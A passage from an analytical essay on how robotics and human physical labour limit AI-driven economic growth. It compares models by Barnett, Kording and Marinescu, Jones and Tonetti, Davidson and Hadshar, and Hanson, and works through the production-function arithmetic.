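These arguments are convincing about the order of events, but the length of the gap between AGI and useful robots depends partly on how AGI is defined. Davidson's 2023 definition counts deciding how to move as cognitive labour. Under that definition, a shortage of data on movement would delay AGI itself, and the gap would be only the time needed to build the bodies. If AGI only has to do office work, the gap would also include the time AI needs to learn to control a body. Two forecasters could therefore agree on when the first useful robot plumber will arrive but disagree by years about how long after AGI that will be.

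In any case, a long gap would make physical labour more important to a forecast, because the economy would spend those years with abundant AI but limited human manual labour. Davidson and Hadshar include this period as a first stage in which AI directs human manual workers. For example, workers might wear phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI monitor their work and advise them in real time. Former office workers would also take up manual jobs, since nobody would need their cognitive labour.

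A modeller could reasonably leave robots out of a forecast for the first year or two after AGI because there would be few of them. But the equations would still need a term for the physical labour of people on building sites and in factories, and that term would have to limit output. The Full Takeoff Model has no such term, so its order of automation cannot show what happens after AGI arrives but before robots are common.

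### Do robots follow from AGI?

Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues the opposite, that physical automation would follow from AGI without a separate breakthrough. An AI that could do every remote job, he says, would have to be good at everything from mechanical engineering to animation. These jobs need spatial reasoning, physical prediction, real-time control and the ability to keep learning, and he argues that an AI with those skills could also operate a machine.

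He also argues that the machines are already good enough. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. Machines controlled by people have done much more varied work. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery.

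This history shows that a machine with a skilled controller can do skilled physical work, but not that it can do so as quickly or cheaply as a person. Binder acknowledges that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present. This may be because employers had to pay for both the machine and its operator, so a manipulator would have cost more than a worker on the spot even if it worked equally well. AI would remove the operator's wage, but the remaining cost would depend on how fast the machine works and how often it breaks.

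Critics think that physical skill is a hard problem in its own right. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* argued in January 2024 that capable robots could be as hard to build as software with human-level cognitive abilities. It also said that people who predicted explosive growth assumed cognitive advances would spread to the physical world, but said little about how. These forecasters expected AI to speed up robotics research, which assumes that the research is held back by a lack of intelligence rather than a lack of real-world experiments.

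The clearest example is the human hand, which Lee points out has a great many touch sensors and can apply exactly the force needed to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated Lee's debate with Cotra, summarised an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that existing sensors cannot record the signals from which an AI could learn human dexterity. If Brooks is right, greater intelligence alone would not give an AI that dexterity, because it would lack the data to learn from.

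*The AI industrial explosion*, which makes the case for physical automation at greater length, answers the objection that physical practice is slow. A grasp or a fine adjustment takes a second or two, so a fleet of robot arms or a simulator could practise enormous numbers of them. It adds that a tradesman's unwritten knowledge is no special obstacle, since an AI would already have to learn that kind of knowledge for remote work. These arguments don't fully answer Brooks, because practising a grasp a million times teaches an AI little about pressure if the robot cannot feel it.

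Binder replies that many jobs don't need a humanlike hand. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Amputees can still balance and feel with the rest of their bodies, so the comparison overstates a little what a robot could do with a hook. But factories could also be redesigned around machines, for example by mounting a tool directly on a robot arm. Lee agrees with much of this. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with crude hands could do most tasks, though existing machines might first need bigger knobs.

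Reliability may therefore matter more than dexterity. Binder calculates that a 30,000-dollar robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced a worker who cost 30 dollars an hour. Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. At 30 dollars an hour, that robot would have done about 5,000 dollars' worth of work before it failed. However clever the AI controlling it, the robot could make money only if each repair cost less than that. People or other robots would also have to do the repairs.

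Cotra agrees more with Binder. She thinks today's humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies. If so, better AI would make existing robots useful, and the main question would be how many of them there were. She thinks AI will more likely than not be able to sustain itself without people within ten years, while Lee's median is 50 years. They also disagree about how quickly superintelligent AI could invent entirely new technology, so their views on robots don't explain the whole gap.

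Even if Binder is completely right, his argument supports putting robots into the models. AGI may automatically give an AI the skill to lay bricks, but it cannot lay any until someone has built the machines, which Binder himself expects to take years. Models such as *GATE*, which let AI do physical tasks without any robots, assume that the machines are available as soon as the skill is.

*The Economist* came to a similar conclusion in a 2026 editorial that Infobae published in Spanish. It argued that any analysis of how AI will transform the economy is incomplete without general-purpose robots, because AI can increasingly supply the intelligence and robots the physical strength. It called the idea that AI will affect only cognitive work one of the most simplistic assumptions in the debate. It added that reluctant local authorities and resistance from taxi drivers and others are keeping driverless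 cars from spreading as fast as the technology allows, and that robots might meet even more hostility. A complete model would therefore need to include both robots and a delay in their adoption.

The editorial is a serious objection to any GDP forecast in which office work changes radically while building sites, kitchens and hospitals stay as they are. It doesn't undermine a model of AI research that covers only software, because the editorial is about the economy.

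### Robots as an unknown quantity

The remaining defence of leaving robotics out is that it would add parameters nobody can estimate. A modeller would need to know at least what robots cost, how long they last, how quickly factories can make more, and how easily they can replace human workers.

Some of these numbers are poor. Davidson and Hadshar looked for an experience curve for robots, which would show how much production must grow before the cost halves, and found no trustworthy data. The investment firm ARK Invest estimates that the cost halves with each doubling of production, but doesn't provide the raw data. Estimates for other industries range from one doubling to ten. For computer chips, the figure is only 0.2, so their cost has halved several times with each doubling. Davidson and Hadshar settled on one to five doublings before robots become twice as easy to make.

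This kind of uncertainty has not usually stopped modellers of takeoff. Davidson's range for how much more compute AGI would need than partial automation was extremely wide, so he ran 10,000 simulations with different values for each uncertain number and reported the whole spread of results. A factor-of-five uncertainty in the experience curve for robots is tiny in comparison, and he could have handled it the same way. He also left training data out of the model, but he listed this as a limitation that could make takeoff slower or faster, depending on how quickly the supply of data could grow.

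Some of the unknown numbers might not matter much. Binder found that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly change the growth rate of a fully automated economy, because they make up such a small part of its output. That result applies once automation is complete. During the transition, when there are few robots and few machines to build them, the cost of robots and the speed of producing them would matter much more.

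Leaving robots out of a model still involves a guess about their cost. It implies either that robots are infinitely expensive, if people do all the physical work forever, or that they are free, if AI takes over physical work without any new machines. Binder's figure of $30,000 may be wrong by a factor of ten, but it is a better guess than either of those.

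## How much could output grow while people still do the physical work?

Suppose AI can do every job that needs only a computer, but robots arrive years later. Remote work becomes almost free, while the supply of builders, nurses and cooks grows only as fast as people can change jobs. Estimates of how far output could rise run from less than 20 percent to a hundredfold or more. Most of that range comes from disagreement about σ, the elasticity of substitution between the work AI takes over and the work people still do.

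### Barnett's two scenarios

Barnett's model for Epoch AI is the CES formula with two inputs, remote labour (R) and non-remote labour (N). R has a weight of 0.34, his estimate of the share of tasks that people can do remotely, and N has a weight of 0.66. He multiplies the remote workforce by 100 to 1,000, which would take tens of billions of digital workers in data centres, and calculates how much output would rise with a pessimistic σ of 0.5 and an optimistic σ of 10.

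In the pessimistic case ρ is −1, and the formula becomes:

Y = 1 / (0.34/R + 0.66/N)

R and N both start at 1, so output does too. As AI multiplies R, the first fraction approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.66, or about 1.5 times its starting level. People who lose remote jobs can raise that limit by taking physical ones, and Barnett assumes about half of them do. If remote workers are 34 percent of the workforce, the physical workforce grows from 66 to 83 percent of all workers. This 26 percent increase in physical labour raises the limit to about 1.9 times the starting level. Barnett rounds this up and says GDP could double.

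The table gives the results of the same formula for a wider range of σ.

| σ | Output with 100 times the remote labour | With 1,000 times | With 1,000 times, if half the displaced workers take physical jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | 26 | 240 | 240 |
| 10 | 31 | 300 | 300 |

Raising σ above 4 makes little difference. Retraining office workers as electricians makes a real difference only when σ is low, because otherwise the economy barely needs more electricians.

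Barnett thinks the optimistic case, which he describes as growth by a factor of more than 10, is more likely. That figure is modest compared with what his formula gives. He considers a tenfold rise probable and does not rule out a hundredfold one. Over a decade, a doubling means growth of about 7 percent a year and a tenfold rise about 26 percent, slightly below the usual threshold for explosive growth. He adds that the formula may underestimate growth because it assumes constant returns to scale, whereas a larger economy also produces more inventions.

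### Is remote work a good substitute for physical work?

Barnett's main evidence for a high σ comes from the pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to working from home in early 2020, and GDP fell by about 9.2 percent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. He argues that GDP would have fallen much more if remote and in-person work were strong complements, especially since millions of people also stopped working altogether. Fitting the formula to US data since 2008 gave him a σ of 12.9, though he says to take it with "a huge grain of salt".

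The pandemic showed that people could do many office tasks from home, but it did not show how well extra accounting can make up for missing bricklaying, which is what σ measures here. The tasks that moved home were also the easiest to move, so they are a poor guide to the rest. The US government was spending heavily to support the economy, which kept output higher than it would otherwise have been. Barnett acknowledges that GDP statistics may have missed the lower quality of some remote services, such as video medical appointments.

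Barnett considers a related possibility, that GDP held up because the remote share of work is larger than it looks, and not because σ is high. He thinks the distinction hardly matters, since a larger remote share would give AI more work to take over, but it makes a great difference to the size of the effect. With a remote share of 60 percent and a σ of 0.5, output could rise by a factor of 2.5, or 4.4 if half the displaced workers changed jobs. Either would be an extraordinary boom, but far below a factor of 300.

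Barnett's second piece of evidence is a meta-analysis of 682 estimates, from 72 studies, of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between skilled and unskilled labour. Most of the estimates were between 1 and 3, but the true value appeared to be closer to 4 after correction for publication bias. Barnett uses skill as a proxy for remote work because jobs that need a degree can more often be done from home.

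This is better evidence than the pandemic, but education is only a rough proxy for whether work can be done remotely. Surgeons are highly skilled but have to be in the room, while call-centre workers need no degree and could work from anywhere. More importantly, graduates can replace other workers partly because they can also do physical work. Unlike an AI without a robot, a philosophy graduate can wait tables or drive a van if those jobs pay better.

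The pessimistic value, 0.5, is no better supported. Barnett took it from studies of how consumers divide their spending between food and everything else, reasoning that few things are harder to replace than food. That makes 0.5 a reasonable guess at a low value, but the value for production could be lower still, and some economists who study automation use a lower one.

### Why a high σ today might not last

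Even a perfect measurement of today's σ would not rule out a bottleneck later. An economy's σ is an average over many industries and products, and it can change as AI changes what people make and buy.

A hypothetical economy makes two products that customers regard as interchangeable. An hour's worth of the online product takes 54 minutes of remote work and 6 minutes of physical work, and the in-person product takes the reverse. As in Barnett's model, remote work is 34 percent of the total. With an extra hour of remote work, firms make more of the online product and slightly less of the in-person one, and total output rises by one hour's worth. An extra hour of physical work raises total output by the same amount. An economist measuring σ would conclude that the two kinds of labour are perfect substitutes.

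As AI multiplies the remote labour, output keeps rising in a straight line until there is about 17 times as much remote labour as at the start. By then, firms have stopped making the in-person product, and every physical worker is supplying those 6 minutes in the hour. Output has reached 6.6 times its original level, and more AI cannot raise it further. The economist could not have predicted this limit from the original data.

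Barnett's conclusion could still hold, since output in the example rises a long way before it stops. The ceiling depends on how much physical work the least physical products still need. If the online product took 1 percent physical work instead of 10 percent, the ceiling would be 66 times, and at 30 percent it would be 2.2 times. Software and films may be close to 1 percent, but few people would accept them in place of food and housing.

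### Kording and Marinescu's two sectors

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, model an economy that needs both a physical sector and an intelligence sector. The intelligence sector covers work that people can do virtually, so it corresponds to Barnett's remote work and not to all cognitive labour. Surgery, classroom teaching and arguing a case in court belong to the physical sector, however much thought they take.

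With their baseline values, the physical sector's output P, the intelligence sector's output I and total output Y are:

P = [a K_P^ρ + (1 − a) L_P^ρ]^(1/ρ)

I = [m^(1−r) K_I^r + (1 − m)^(1−r) L_I^r]^(θ/r)

Y = [τ P^ρ + (1 − τ) I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K_P is physical capital and K_I is AI capital, which the paper treats as effective compute. L_P and L_I are the workers in the physical and intelligence sectors, who move freely between the two until wages are equal. The share of intelligence tasks that AI has automated is m. The weight on physical capital is a, and τ is the weight on the physical sector. The parameter r reflects how easily one intelligence task can replace another, and θ is slightly below 1, so doubling all inputs to the intelligence sector slightly less than doubles its output.

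Nobody has directly measured the σ between these two sectors. Kording and Marinescu borrow a value of 0.6 from studies of capital and labour in US manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labour the intelligent one. That makes ρ about −0.67, so the two sectors are complements. As I grows without limit, I^ρ shrinks to zero and output approaches τ^(1/ρ) × P. They call this intelligence saturation. In their article *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, they illustrate it with a baseball player who has an infinitely clever brain but still misses balls that are too fast or too far away.

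In their baseline, the output gains from adding more AI shrink quickly. Once AI has automated every intelligence task and all workers have moved to the physical sector, a hundredfold increase in AI capital raises output by a factor of 2.9. A second hundredfold increase adds 9 percent, and unlimited AI after that adds less than 1 percent.

Kording and Marinescu roughly estimate that computers had already automated 14 percent of intelligence tasks by 2018. Starting from there, their baseline implies that unlimited AI could raise output at most about sixfold. This matches Davidson's wild guess for unlimited AGI with fixed capital, but the match means little because they chose τ = 0.2 to illustrate a particular pattern of wages, not to fit data. They also try 0.1 and 0.35, which put the ceiling at roughly 14 times and 3 times the starting level. A σ below 1 guarantees a ceiling, but its height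 depends as much on the weight of the physical sector as on σ, and that weight is harder to estimate.

### What happens to wages?

In the baseline model, the wage is proportional to (Y/L_P)^(1/σ), which is output per physical worker raised to the power 1.67. Automation therefore raises wages if it increases output by a larger percentage than the number of physical workers. If output rises by 2 percent and the physical workforce rises by 3 percent, wages fall by about 1.7 percent.

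Abundant AI makes physical workers more valuable. For example, better planning can let the same kitchen staff serve more customers. But AI also displaces people from intelligence jobs, and they crowd into a physical sector with a limited number of kitchens, trucks and tools. In the baseline simulation, the first effect is larger early on and the second is larger later, so wages rise and then fall.

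That hump comes from the baseline simulation, in which AI takes over more tasks while AI capital stays fixed. Kording and Marinescu also simulate five years of automation during which AI capital keeps growing. If it doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off. If it doubles every two years, wages rise more slowly but still don't fall. These versions seem more relevant than the baseline, given how fast companies are adding computing power.

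Wages fall for a time when AI capital doubles every two years and σ is 1.33 instead of 0.6. Customers can then replace in-person services with virtual ones fairly easily, which hurts the workers who have just moved into those services. After full automation, wages recover and can grow without limit, because output can too. So the values of σ that are best for output are the worst for workers during the transition. Kording and Marinescu suggest slowing automation and investing in physical capital in the meantime. When they double physical capital in the baseline, wages rise faster and reach a higher peak.

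The evidence cited for saturation fits other explanations equally well. Information technology added at most 1 percentage point a year to growth at its height in the 1990s and 2000s, even though computing was becoming cheaper very quickly. In a Danish study, workers who used chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time. Saturation could explain both findings, but firms may instead have been slow to reorganise, and the chatbots in the study could do only a small part of anyone's job.

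The main limitation of Kording and Marinescu's model is that its ceiling assumes fixed physical capital (K_P). They make this assumption because physical capital grows much more slowly than AI. A reader of their article objected that intelligence could design robots and the processes for manufacturing them, and so enlarge the physical sector too. That would raise K_P, and the ceiling with it. The assumption is reasonable for a few years, but it can't support a claim about AI's ultimate effect on growth.

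### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, make an even less optimistic assumption about substitution. They treat the economy as a chain of tasks, all of them essential, so that the weakest links limit what the chain can do. If AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that currently pays for those tasks. This is the same limit as in Barnett's pessimistic case, with s in place of his 0.34. Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, so at σ = 0.5 infinite software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent. For cognitive work as a whole, they assume that s is a third of GDP, which is half of all labour income. AI that did an infinite amount of cognitive work would then raise GDP by 50 percent.

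In March 2026, Jones and Tonetti revised their January estimate. They lowered σ to 0.3, and the gain from automating all cognitive work fell to 18 percent. Barnett's optimistic scenario describes roughly the same event, but the two results differ by a factor of more than 200. The shares are almost identical, so the gap comes from σ.

The 18 and 50 percent figures assume that displaced workers produce nothing in their new jobs. In Jones and Tonetti's split, cognitive labour, physical labour and capital each account for about a third of output. If every displaced worker became a competent physical worker, physical labour would double, and at σ = 0.5 output would rise to twice its original level instead of 1.5 times. The gain is limited because the extra workers would have to share the existing machines and buildings. Barnett's formula does not include this limit because it contains no capital.

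The best-known estimates from the January paper are that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040 and 19 percent higher by 2060 than it would be if growth continued at a constant rate. Jones and Tonetti got these numbers from a simulation in which machines of every kind, including physical ones, keep taking over tasks much as they have since 1950. The numbers therefore do not measure what would happen if AI did all the cognitive work. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, contrasts the 4 percent with the far larger effects that AI researchers expect.

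The simulation starts from Jones and Tonetti's estimate that machines did about a third of all tasks in 1950 and 81 percent by 2023. Productivity grows by 0.5 percent a year on tasks that people do, and about 5 percentage points faster on tasks that machines already do. Part of output pays for research that improves the machines, and firms then hand more tasks to them. This loop makes growth accelerate for at least 75 years, but very slowly, because output still depends on the shrinking set of tasks that people do. Growth eventually explodes in this version, but Jones and Tonetti roughly calculate that income would take 178 years to become infinite.

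These forecasts are quite sensitive to the assumptions. Adding a one-off 25 percent improvement in research productivity makes output 22 percent higher after 20 years, instead of 4 percent. In the March version, with the lower σ, the gain by 2060 drops from 19 to 13 percent. But if machines throughout the economy improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth would approach 10 percent a year by 2040, and income would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people.

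The historical data are also shaky. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT estimate which tasks firms had automated in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people in the March version drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti warned that the numbers would change, which they later did.

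Their qualitative argument is stronger. Jones points out in a 2026 talk that a phone now holds about 100 million times as many transistors as a chip did in the early 1970s, yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year. If 5 percent of tasks always needed people, infinite productivity on the other 95 percent would multiply output by 20 at σ = 0.5 and by only 3.6 at σ = 0.3. His examples of tasks that may need people for decades, such as rewiring an old building or looking after a confused patient at night, mostly require a body.

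One critique, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. It forecasts that robots will match people at general physical work by around 2030, and that growth will be at least 30 percent a year by 2040. In a later version of the model, with σ at 0.2, growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Most of the difference comes from when robots arrive, and hardly any from how well remote work can replace physical work. If robots do arrive by around 2030, the ceilings above might last only a few years.

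### Could AI make human hands more productive?

The discussion so far has assumed that AI makes physical workers more valuable without making them any better at physical work. In their note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar say they think this leaves out a large gain. They suggest that AI could advise each worker in real time, find better ways to run whole factories, and coordinate thousands of people on a complicated project. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over.

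Their figure is the product of three factors, which strictly come to 12:

- More productive workers: about 2 times
- Better-run organisations: about 3 times
- More manual workers: about 2 times

The first factor assumes that AI could bring most workers close to the level of the best. Davidson and Hadshar cite studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and note that US labourers earn from $13 to $26 an hour. Coaching could probably close some of the gap in output, but part of it reflects strength, stamina and years of practice, which advice through an earpiece can't supply. Pay also varies with the local cost of living. Nobody has shown that today's best workers are at the limit of what a person can do, so AI might help some people surpass them.

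The factor of 3 for organisations matters most and is probably the least secure. It rests on the observation that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Good management explains some of their lead, and AI could spread good management cheaply. But top firms may also have better equipment, locations and staff. To the extent that their lead comes from hiring the best workers, the estimate counts the same advantage twice.

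For the last factor, Davidson and Hadshar say only that the manual workforce "could easily" double as people leave cognitive jobs. The possible increase depends on what counts as manual work. If 34 percent of workers are remote and all of them switch, the physical workforce grows by only about half. If about 35 percent of US work hours are physical, as McKinsey estimates, it could nearly triple. Both calculations assume that a former lawyer would be as productive as an experienced roofer. This factor also overlaps with Barnett's 1.9, which already includes workers who change jobs, so multiplying the two estimates would count those workers twice.

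Output also rises by less than physical labour does if capital stays fixed. Suppose again that cognitive labour, physical labour and capital each account for a third of output, that σ is 0.5, and that AI supplies unlimited cognitive labour. If the whole tenfold gain goes to physical labour, total output rises only 2.7 times, because ten times the bricklaying needs more bricks, cranes and trucks. Output rises much more if improved management also gets more out of the machines. With a factor of 3 on everything and a further factor of 4 on physical labour, it rises about 7 times.

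Davidson and Hadshar call their note rough, and a twofold or threefold gain in physical productivity would be easier to defend than a tenfold one. But their argument shows a weakness in the saturation models. Kording and Marinescu's ceiling is the output of workers and machines whose own productivity never improves, and Jones and Tonetti's static calculation holds the productivity of physical work fixed. If most building sites and hospitals waste half their workers' time, better planning could double their output without robots.

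The timing of the gain is as uncertain as its size. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to come fairly early because it needs only cognitive AI, but they add that regulation and people's ability to adapt could slow it. A tenfold rise in output would mean growth of 58 percent a year if spread over five years, or about 12 percent a year if spread over 20. In both cases the gain happens only once. After everyone who can do physical work is doing it as well as a person can, further growth requires more machines or better technology.

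## How can physical labour and robots be put into the production function?

An economy can manufacture more robots but not more people, so adding robots to a production function can change the long-run growth rate as well as the level of output. The equations are easiest to follow if one starts with an economy without AI or robots, then adds AI, then robots.

### From ordinary machines to AI workers

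Suppose capital earns a third of all income and labour earns the rest:

Y = A K^(1/3) L^(2/3)

If firms double their machines but keep the same number of workers, output rises by only 26 percent, while twice as many machines wear out. Capital grows by whatever people invest, minus whatever wears out:

Change in K per year = sY − δK

Here s is the share of output reinvested and δ (depreciation) is the share of capital that wears out each year. If s is 25 percent and δ is 5 percent, the capital stock stops growing when it is worth five years' output, because all investment then goes into replacing worn-out machines.

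This function has an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. Trammell and Korinek explain that if σ is below 1, adding machines can raise output only up to a limit, even if the machines never wear out. They conclude that growth in rich countries cannot have come mainly from adding machines. If it had, capital's share of income should have fallen towards zero, but it has stayed at about a third.

Now split labour into cognitive labour C and physical labour P, each with a third of income:

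Y = A K^(1/3) C^(1/3) P^(1/3)

C is the cognitive work done by people plus the work done by AI. The economy can manufacture chips, so it can expand both K and C. Doubling both raises output by 59 percent, compared with 26 percent from doubling only one. Because output still less than doubles, depreciation catches up with investment again, but at a higher level of output. If σ were 0.5, even unlimited machines and AI workers could only triple output, because the fixed supply of physical labour would limit it.

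Economists still build models with AI but no robots. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers the years to 2030 with a model in which AI automates a growing share of cognitive work.

### Adding robots

In the last step, P becomes the physical work done by people plus the work done by robots. The economy can now produce more of every input. As AI workers and robots multiply, the fixed number of people eventually makes almost no difference to output.

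Let K now stand for all physical capital, and suppose a third of it is ordinary machines, a third chips and a third robots. Each unit of capital in chips supplies c units of cognitive labour, and each unit in robots supplies r units of physical labour. Output is then:

Y = A (K/3)^(1/3) (cK/3)^(1/3) (rK/3)^(1/3) = qK, where q = A(cr)^(1/3)/3

Doubling the capital stock now doubles output. The number q is how much output one unit of capital produces in a year. Putting qK in place of Y in the equation for capital gives (sq − δ)K as the yearly change in K, so the growth rate of both capital and output is:

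Growth = s·q − δ

This rate does not fall as the economy grows, even if σ is not 1. With constant returns to scale, doubling every input doubles output for any σ, so once all the inputs can be produced, σ affects only the size of q.

The cost of robots also has its effect through q. In this example, making robots ten times as expensive would cut q by 54 percent. Binder found that a similar price rise made little difference, but in his calculation robots and chips were a very small part of output, whereas here robots are a third of all capital.

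If technology improves as well, q rises and growth accelerates. Trammell and Korinek describe robots whose number doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

### A worked example

Let q be 0.5, so that two dollars of capital produce one dollar of output a year. Korinek and Suh (2024) used this value in their scenarios, and Latham-Proença (2026) discusses it in *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note for Coefficient Giving. With 10 percent depreciation, Korinek and Suh found that households would reinvest 56 percent of output. Growth is then 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 18 percent a year.

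The table shows how much this depends on the other two numbers.

| Share of output reinvested | Growth if 5% of capital wears out each year | If 10% wears out | If 17% wears out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.5% | 2.5% | −4.5% |
| 56% | 23% | 18% | 11% |
| 100% | 45% | 40% | 33% |

Full automation is therefore not enough for explosive growth. The formula gives continuous growth rates, so the usual threshold of a 30 percent rise in output over a year corresponds to about 26 percent in the table. With q at 0.5 and depreciation at 10 percent, an economy would have to reinvest about 72 percent of its output to reach that rate (0.72 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.26). If it reinvested only a quarter, it would grow no faster than many countries do now. The bottom row shows the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest the economy could grow if nobody consumed anything.

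The last column is plausible if chips and robots wear out or become obsolete quickly. In the US data in Growiec (2025), *Hardware, Software, and the Future of Economic Growth*, depreciation ranges from 2.6 percent a year for buildings to 31.5 percent for computers. An economy with half its capital in each would lose about 17 percent of its capital a year.

In Korinek and Suh's model, households save 56 percent because capital earns such a high return, but the figure also depends on how willing people are to postpone consumption. Korinek and Suh set the parameter for this at 2; with a value of 3, growth would be 12 percent instead of 18. Trammell and Korinek note that a higher return could raise or lower saving.

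Now suppose one essential input still has to come from people. It has a weight of 10 percent, the number of people is fixed, and technology doesn't improve. The rest of the economy is the same as in the 18 percent case.

| | No human input needed | Human input, σ = 1 | Human input, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth at the start | 18% | 16% | 16% |
| After 10 years | 18% | 12% | 7% |
| After 25 years | 18% | 9% | 1.5% |
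| After 50 years | 18% | 6% | 0.2% |
| Output after 25 years, compared with the start | 90 times | 20 times | 5.7 times |

Growth eventually stops in both human-input cases. With σ at 1, the economy booms for decades, but with σ at 0.5, the boom is nearly over after 25 years and output never reaches seven times its original level. Both cases start with the same growth rate, so a few years of very fast growth wouldn't show that the economy had escaped its bottlenecks.

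The human input could be a physical task that robots can't do, but it could also be non-physical, and robots remove only the physical bottleneck. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that if people keep making the high-level managerial and political decisions, those decisions will limit output in the same way.

### How cheap does a robot have to be?

So far the example has assumed that firms build robots as soon as they can. Trammell and Korinek work out when it would pay to do so. A firm should build a robot if it costs less than:

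(K/L) × (1 − α)/α

Here K/L is capital per worker, and α is capital's share of income before there are any robots. The robot has to replace one worker completely and last as long as other capital. Erdil and Besiroglu put the US capital stock at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million, or about $424,000 per worker. If α is a third, a robot would be worth building at any price up to about $850,000.

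Today's robots cost far less than this limit (Binder's figure was $30,000 each), so the main thing holding them back must be that they can't do everything a worker does. The limit also rises as capital per worker grows. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines that can do all work are possible at any price, they will eventually be worth building even if they never get cheaper.

A robot has to be much cheaper to cause explosive growth than to be worth building. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output would grow by more than 30 percent a year if the cost of an AI worker were below:

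$150,000 × s^(10/7)

If people reinvest a quarter of output, the limit is about $21,000. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the actual cost at $15,000, which would require an economy to reinvest only 20 percent. But their estimate covers only computing and electricity, even though their AI workers replace people in every kind of job.

Giving a third of the AI workers a $30,000 robot body raises the average cost per worker to $25,000 and the necessary reinvestment share to 29 percent. If every AI worker needed a body, the share would be 43 percent. These increases are significant, but they don't rule out explosive growth. The calculation could still be too optimistic because it assumes depreciation is much smaller than 30 percent a year, which may be wrong for chips and for robots that work around the clock. But a robot that works around the clock could also replace several workers.

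### Hanson's machine workers

The economist Robin Hanson put machine workers into a growth model around 2001. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, output depends on labour, ordinary computers and other capital:

Y = A L^0.25 M^0.02 K^0.5, where L = H + U

M stands for ordinary computers, H for human workers and U for machines intelligent enough to replace those workers. While computers are expensive, U is zero, and machines only help people do their jobs. Once the price falls far enough, investors start buying machine workers, and the labour force can grow as fast as investors want.

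Hanson assumed that computer prices halve every two years, general technology improves by 1 percent a year and the population grows by 1.5 percent a year. Under these assumptions, output grows by 4.3 percent a year without machine workers. Adding them raises growth to 45 percent a year, so output doubles every 18 months.

The exponents in Hanson's model add up to 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Growth therefore does not equal s·q − δ, and reinvestment alone could not sustain it. Most of the growth comes from machine workers getting cheaper every year, and Hanson assumed that their price follows the same trend as that of computers. Hanson mentioned that a machine mind would need a well-engineered android body to do physical work, but the equations include no separate price for the body.

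Separating the two prices makes a large difference to growth. If ordinary computers still halve in price every two years, but a complete machine worker, including its body, does so only every ten, Hanson's equations give growth of about 15 percent instead of 45. If the machine worker's price didn't fall at all, growth would be about 7 percent. The tenfold acceleration therefore requires robot bodies to follow something like Moore's law, the long-running trend of chips getting cheaper.

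Hanson also modelled a case where some jobs are kept for people, for instance because customers prefer a human. If those jobs have an exponent of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months rather than every 18. The slowdown is milder than in the table above because σ is 1 in Hanson's model and technology keeps improving.

Other simplifications make growth too fast. The model assumes that capital never wears out and that factories produce new machines instantly. But Hanson called the main estimate conservative, because it assumes technology doesn't improve any faster when the economy grows faster. In a variant where technology improves with production experience, moving less than 4 percent of labour's share to machines shortens the doubling time from 16 years to about one. Moving slightly more makes growth accelerate without limit. Because the variant is so sensitive to small changes, it shows what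 could happen but is not much use for choosing a numerical estimate.

### Can robots build robots?

Under the equation Y = qK, the economy can turn output directly into robots. But a robot factory also needs workers, and if only people can do that work, the number of people still limits the number of robots.

Trammell and Korinek's longer survey describes a 2017 model by Mookherjee and Ray in which a robot replaces one person in producing ordinary goods, but only a fraction D of a person in producing robots. For robots to multiply on their own, each robot that makes robots has to yield more than one robot's worth of new work, even when machines are plentiful and there are no people.

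Suppose that, with plenty of machinery, one person's work in a robot factory yields three units of robot work. If a robot is half as good as a person at this job, its work yields 1.5 units. The surplus can go into making more robots, and output can keep growing in proportion to capital. If the robot is a quarter as good, its work yields 0.75 units. The factories then depend on people indefinitely, and robots raise the limit on output but don't remove it.

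A robot that could cook, clean and lay bricks might therefore do less for long-run growth than one that could only assemble and repair other robots. The condition also covers the rest of the supply chain, because robots that assemble robots still need motors, and motors need copper. In the survey's simplified version, robot work is used up as soon as factories produce it, so there is no stock of long-lasting robots. This makes the condition clear, but the version is of little use for estimating how long the build-up would take.

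Trammell and Korinek also consider the opposite case, in which robots can produce all capital goods but people are still essential for consumer goods such as care. Capital can then grow very fast. If consumer goods have a σ of 1 and capital has an exponent of 0.5, consumption grows 9 percent a year when capital grows 18 percent. If σ is below 1, extra machines soon stop raising consumption. In either case, GDP might grow quickly while most investment went into more factories, so it would be a poor guide to living standards.

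### Action and instruction

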